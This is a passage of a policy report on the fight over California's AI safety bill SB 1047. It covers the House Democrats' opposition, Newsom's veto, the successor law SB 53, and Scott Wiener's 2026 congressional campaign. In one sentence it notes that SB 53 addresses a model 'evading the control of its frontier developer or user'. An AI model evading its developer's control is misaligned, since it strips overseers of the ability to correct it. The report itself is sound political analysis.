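Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act against preemption, meaning displacement by federal law. But they thought that on AI safety, "state legislative bodies should defer". They argued that AI crosses state borders, that the United States had to protect its lead over China, and that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries.

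Wiener partly agreed, telling Bloomberg TV in August that AI regulation "should be handled at the federal level" but that Congress had "a very poor record" on technology (Fortune, 2024). In his letter to Lofgren, he wrote that, apart from the TikTok ban, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". It had passed no general law on data privacy, social media harms or net neutrality, and California had legislated on all three.

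The line about floppy disks was an exaggeration. Lofgren and Eshoo could point to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they had helped to write, and to 15 science committee hearings since 2019 that dealt substantially with AI risks. But the Act organised and funded research, and did not require companies to test their models or keep dangerous ones off the market.

Gandhi made the more important legal point, that Congress could replace California's rules if it disliked them. SB 1047 included a clause under which any part of the law preempted by federal law would not apply. Passing the bill first might have forced companies to adapt twice and set a poor example for other states, but the members' case for waiting still depended heavily on Congress acting soon.

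After the veto, Lofgren suggested that Congress would act, saying that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and the members who had requested the veto, asking them to lead on national legislation. The group singled out the whistleblower protections because the members had already said they supported them, according to Chris MacKenzie in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

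Congress later acted on one of the harms Lofgren had called demonstrable. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of people without their consent, and required platforms to remove them on request.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Matsui, California Democrats led by Doris Matsui objected that the moratorium would freeze "vital consumer protections" and asked for bipartisan federal legislation instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. When the proposal returned in November, another letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) opposed putting it into a defence bill, imposing it by executive order or making federal funds depend on it.

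This position differed from Lofgren and Eshoo's in 2024 but did not necessarily contradict it. They had asked one state to hold back while Congress worked on a law, whereas the moratorium would have required every state to hold back whether or not Congress passed one.

A proposal closer to what they had described appeared in June 2026, when Obernolte, one of the two task force leaders Pelosi had praised, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the bill would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little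 about the dangers of advanced AI.

Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading member of Trahan's own party in the House undercut the draft within a week. It described a split between Democrats who favoured compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation. Lieu, the other task force leader, was by then on a panel considering which AI policies House Democrats should take up if they won a majority in November.

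More than two years after Lofgren and Eshoo asked California to defer to Congress, no federal statute required AI developers to test their models for catastrophic risks or guard against them. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate still debating on 2 December 2026 whether federal law should override the states.

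## Did this opposition bring about the veto, and what law followed?

Newsom used some of the opponents' arguments when he vetoed SB 1047, but there is no direct evidence that they changed his mind. Technology companies and some of his donors also wanted a veto. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept the provisions that Lofgren and Eshoo had praised and left out most of those the opponents had attacked.

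### What Newsom took from the opponents

Newsom's reasons for the veto match the opponents' arguments most closely on evidence. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He refused to settle for one without "an empirical trajectory analysis", apparently meaning a study of how AI's abilities are developing. Lofgren had similarly complained that the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis". Newsom also shared the opponents' worry about innovation.

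He left out Li's main arguments. He did not mention open-weight models, the shutdown requirement or a developer's liability for other people's misuse. He also did not predict that companies would leave California.

Newsom's most prominent reason for the veto was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". The bill's opponents had not made this argument. Li had called the threshold arbitrary but had not asked California to regulate smaller models, and Lofgren and Eshoo had wanted common requirements for firms of all sizes, but not because they thought small models dangerous. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, put support for rejecting it on Newsom's grounds at "zero".

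The premise is reasonable, but it supports extending the bill, and an extension would have burdened the start-ups and university laboratories that the opponents wanted to protect.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", whether or not the setting was risky or the data was sensitive. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Rules about use also work poorly against deliberate misuse. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if terrorists adapted a published model, a law regulating the final user would depend on the terrorists obeying it.

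Newsom sided with Wiener on who should act. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, wanted "severe consequences for bad actors", and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Lofgren and Eshoo had asked the state to defer to Congress. Lofgren commended the veto that day and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level, without mentioning that Newsom disagreed.

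### Eight words in common

In her letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom's message contains the same eight words, so whoever drafted it had probably read her letter or something that borrowed from it. The eight House members reused much of her case when they wrote to Newsom on 15 August, and Lofgren and Eshoo sent him a copy of their letter four days later.

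The match shows that her wording probably reached his office, but not that it persuaded him. A drafter could have borrowed the phrase after Newsom had decided. Lofgren also used it to contrast demonstrable harms such as deepfakes with the hypothetical catastrophes she thought the bill was about, whereas Newsom used it to describe federal guidance on national security risks, including some dangers she considered hypothetical.

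### The lobbying explanation

Many of the bill's supporters believed that wealthy donors had caused the veto. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill, named the investor Ron Conway as the most likely influence. Conway had helped organise technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom and had given $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office. The blog also named the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan.

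Conway's support for Newsom in 2021 is documented, but the blog said only that he "apparently lobbied against the bill" and that his reasons were not fully clear. It gave no account of what any donor told the governor, so the case for donor influence has the same gap as the case for congressional influence.

The companies and the House members made similar arguments, so comparing those arguments cannot separate their influence on the veto. According to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), OpenAI also urged Newsom not to sign, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI and that businesses might leave the state.

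The two explanations are also compatible. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in an article excerpted by Cabinets of Wisdom, called national Democrats "the most powerful allies of industry". Earlier opposition from Pelosi and eight other House Democrats probably made it easier for a Democratic governor to defend vetoing a bill passed by a Democratic legislature, even if it was not the reason for the veto.

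### The sponsors' response

Nathan Calvin, speaking for the CAIS Action Fund, called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety". He said that catastrophic threats might emerge quickly and that the Fund would keep campaigning in California. He did not accuse anyone of improper influence, but Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed "the deep pocketed tech industry". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice warned that AI systems might soon help to shut down the power grid or create biological weapons.

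Senator Scott Wiener complained that, according to Newsom, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while it could still be amended. If Newsom's office did withhold its objections until after that, the Assembly's August amendments could not have addressed them.

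The sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also cited public opinion. Their joint release listed "77% of California voters" among the bill's supporters but did not give the question, the pollster or the date. Brice reported a YouGov poll in which nearly 80 per cent of voters nationally supported the bill, but did not give the question either.

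According to Astral Codex Ten, opponents had published a poll with a slanted question, and supporters then worked with opponents to write a fair one. Californians favoured the bill by 62 to 25 per cent in that version. The 62 per cent figure is the most credible of the three because both sides helped write the question, and it is 15 points lower than the sponsors' figure. Even so, a poll of people who have just heard a short description of a bill is weak evidence of how it would affect open-weight models.

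### Charges of self-interest

Fei-Fei Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million by the time of the veto, according to Brice. Lovely, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, wrote that the start-up's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned fiercely against the bill. He added that neither *Fortune* nor the members of Congress who cited Li's op-ed had disclosed the investment.

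Readers should have been told of the connection, but whether it influenced her is a matter of inference. World Labs would have had duties as the original developer of a model only if it had spent more than $100 million training one, which was over 40 per cent of the money it had raised. Her investor's wider holdings gave it a more obvious interest in the bill than her company had.

The charges against Nancy Pelosi have less support. Astral Codex Ten put her net worth at $240 million, said her investments were weighted towards AI, and asked whether this had affected her position. It also repeated a claim by unnamed insiders that she was working against Wiener so that her daughter Christine could succeed her in the House. The blog called these theories conspiratorial, and it did not show that the bill would have changed the value of any investment she held.

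Pelosi endorsed Wiener's opponent for her seat in 2026, which made the rivalry easier to believe. But that was two years after the debate over the bill, which the eight House Democrats had also opposed even though Wiener was not seeking their seats.

Opponents made a similar charge against Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who held shares in an AI safety company that could have gained customers from a law requiring tests and audits. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave away the shares, worth about $20 million, after critics used them to discredit his lobbying. Giving them away removed that financial interest but could not show what had motivated him before. Hendrycks was also a safety adviser to xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill. That connection attracted less attention. The bill would have regulated companies like xAI, so xAI would more naturally have had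 an interest in opposing it.

### From the expert group to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would advise the state on new safeguards, with Li as one of its leaders. Supporters of SB 1047 saw this as a reward for an opponent. Astral Codex Ten compared it to O. J. Simpson's promise to find the real killer.

The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June 2025 and proved useful to Wiener. Li led the work with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They recommended greater openness about safety practices, protection for whistleblowers, independent evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, but took no position on any particular bill. Wiener's office quoted their finding that companies' own reporting revealed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories",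 whereas Lofgren had seen little evidence of such dangers ten months earlier.

Wiener had started again early in 2025 with SB 53, which contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the two parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had supported from the start. In July, after the experts reported, he added duties to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, as Bloomberg Government reported in *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

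SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The table compares SB 53 with the final text of SB 1047.

| Provision | SB 1047 | What the opponents had said | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests before release; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Lofgren: reliable standard tests did not exist | No prescribed test; developers publish their methods and results |
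| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down copies they control | Li: it would "devastate" open source; Lofgren: nobody would build on a model that could be switched off | None |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages, and penalties tied to the cost of computing | Li and Lofgren: developers would pay for other people's misuse | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the law's own duties |
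| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No specific objection in Lofgren and Eshoo's letters | None required; developers describe any use of outside assessors |
| Public reporting | Redacted protocols and audit reports | Lofgren and Eshoo: "a positive change" | Published frameworks, and a report with each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | No specific objection in Lofgren and Eshoo's letters | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
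| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Lofgren and Eshoo: supported | Mainly employees responsible for safety, with an anonymous channel at large developers |
| CalCompute | A consortium to plan it, if funded | Lofgren and Eshoo: supported, but asked where the money would come from | A consortium to plan it, if funded |

SB 53 therefore keeps all three parts that Lofgren and Eshoo had said they could support. It strengthens public reporting, which becomes the law's main purpose, but protects fewer whistleblowers. It also leaves their question about CalCompute's funding unanswered.

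They might still have objected to SB 53, because it is a state law on a subject they wanted to leave to Congress and it deals with catastrophic risk rather than discrimination or deepfakes. It even covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", as quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

The new law also casts doubt on Newsom's main reason for the veto. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, so it also excludes small models. It reserves most of its duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If the danger from small models had been decisive, Newsom would have had the same reason to reject SB 53, though he could fairly have thought that a crude threshold matters less in a law about disclosure than in one that can block a release.

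The opponents cannot take sole credit for the narrower design, since the experts had recommended much of it. After the veto, Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, also suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections and transparency rules. California adopted whistleblower protections and transparency rules. Illinois took up audits in 2026, when it passed what Scott Wiener's office describes as the nation's first law requiring third-party safety auditors.

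### The contest for Pelosi's seat

Pelosi's retirement opened her San Francisco seat in 2026, and Wiener ran for it. Pelosi endorsed Connie Chan, a city supervisor and fellow Democrat, who became his opponent in the November election.

Both candidates wanted to regulate AI, so the election was not a referendum on SB 1047. *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* (Pho, 2026) reported that they disagreed about how, and that canvassers were preparing for harder questions on the subject after an Anthropic researcher's public outburst in September alarmed many people.

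AI money became an issue in Wiener's race for Congress. On 13 October, Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, described a report that Public First Action had put another $3 million behind Wiener. The group favours AI regulation and receives substantial funding from Anthropic. Zhou noted that the sum could exceed everything Chan's campaign had raised. Wiener answered that he had earned the group's support by getting AI rules passed before any other American legislator, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Newly Elected California Congressman Scott Wiener Vows Push* (2026).

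Wiener's recent positions do not look like favours to Anthropic, although the company has an interest in the rules he writes, just as Li's investors did. After the election he called a report by the evaluation group METR "very concerning". Many readers took the report as evidence that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI contributes meaningfully to its own development. Wiener now wants to block that kind of work.

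Chan conceded on 4 November. Wiener was then ahead by 55.5 to 44.5 per cent with 57 per cent of ballots counted, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Scott Wiener to take over Nancy Pelosi's House seat*.

In February, Wiener said that SB 53 would make a good national standard, as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported. By May he wanted more. His campaign's *Scott Wiener’s Tech Platform* (2026) said that "transparency is not enough" and called for a federal regulator, minimum safety standards and independent checks on compliance. It would also let courts halt development at companies that repeatedly and wilfully broke the rules.

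The platform also described SB 1047 as having made developers "accept liability for harms caused by their systems". This description is broader than the bill's text, and closer to Li's account of the bill than to Wiener's 2024 defence of it.

Since the election Wiener has also endorsed mandatory testing, audits and a kill switch, all of which SB 53 omits. On 3 December he went further and urged Congress to act within its first 100 days, according to Lotz (2026), *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*. He wants to block recursive self-improvement until strong safeguards exist ("if ever", in Lotz's summary). He also wants to cap the computing power that companies use for research, development and training, which SB 1047 would not have done.

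It is uncertain how much of this Wiener can achieve. Pho (2026) noted in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* that he will be a first-term member of a new Democratic majority. He plans to seek a place on a select committee on AI if his party creates one. For a federal regulator, he has pointed to legislation proposed by Ro Khanna, one of the eight House Democrats who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.
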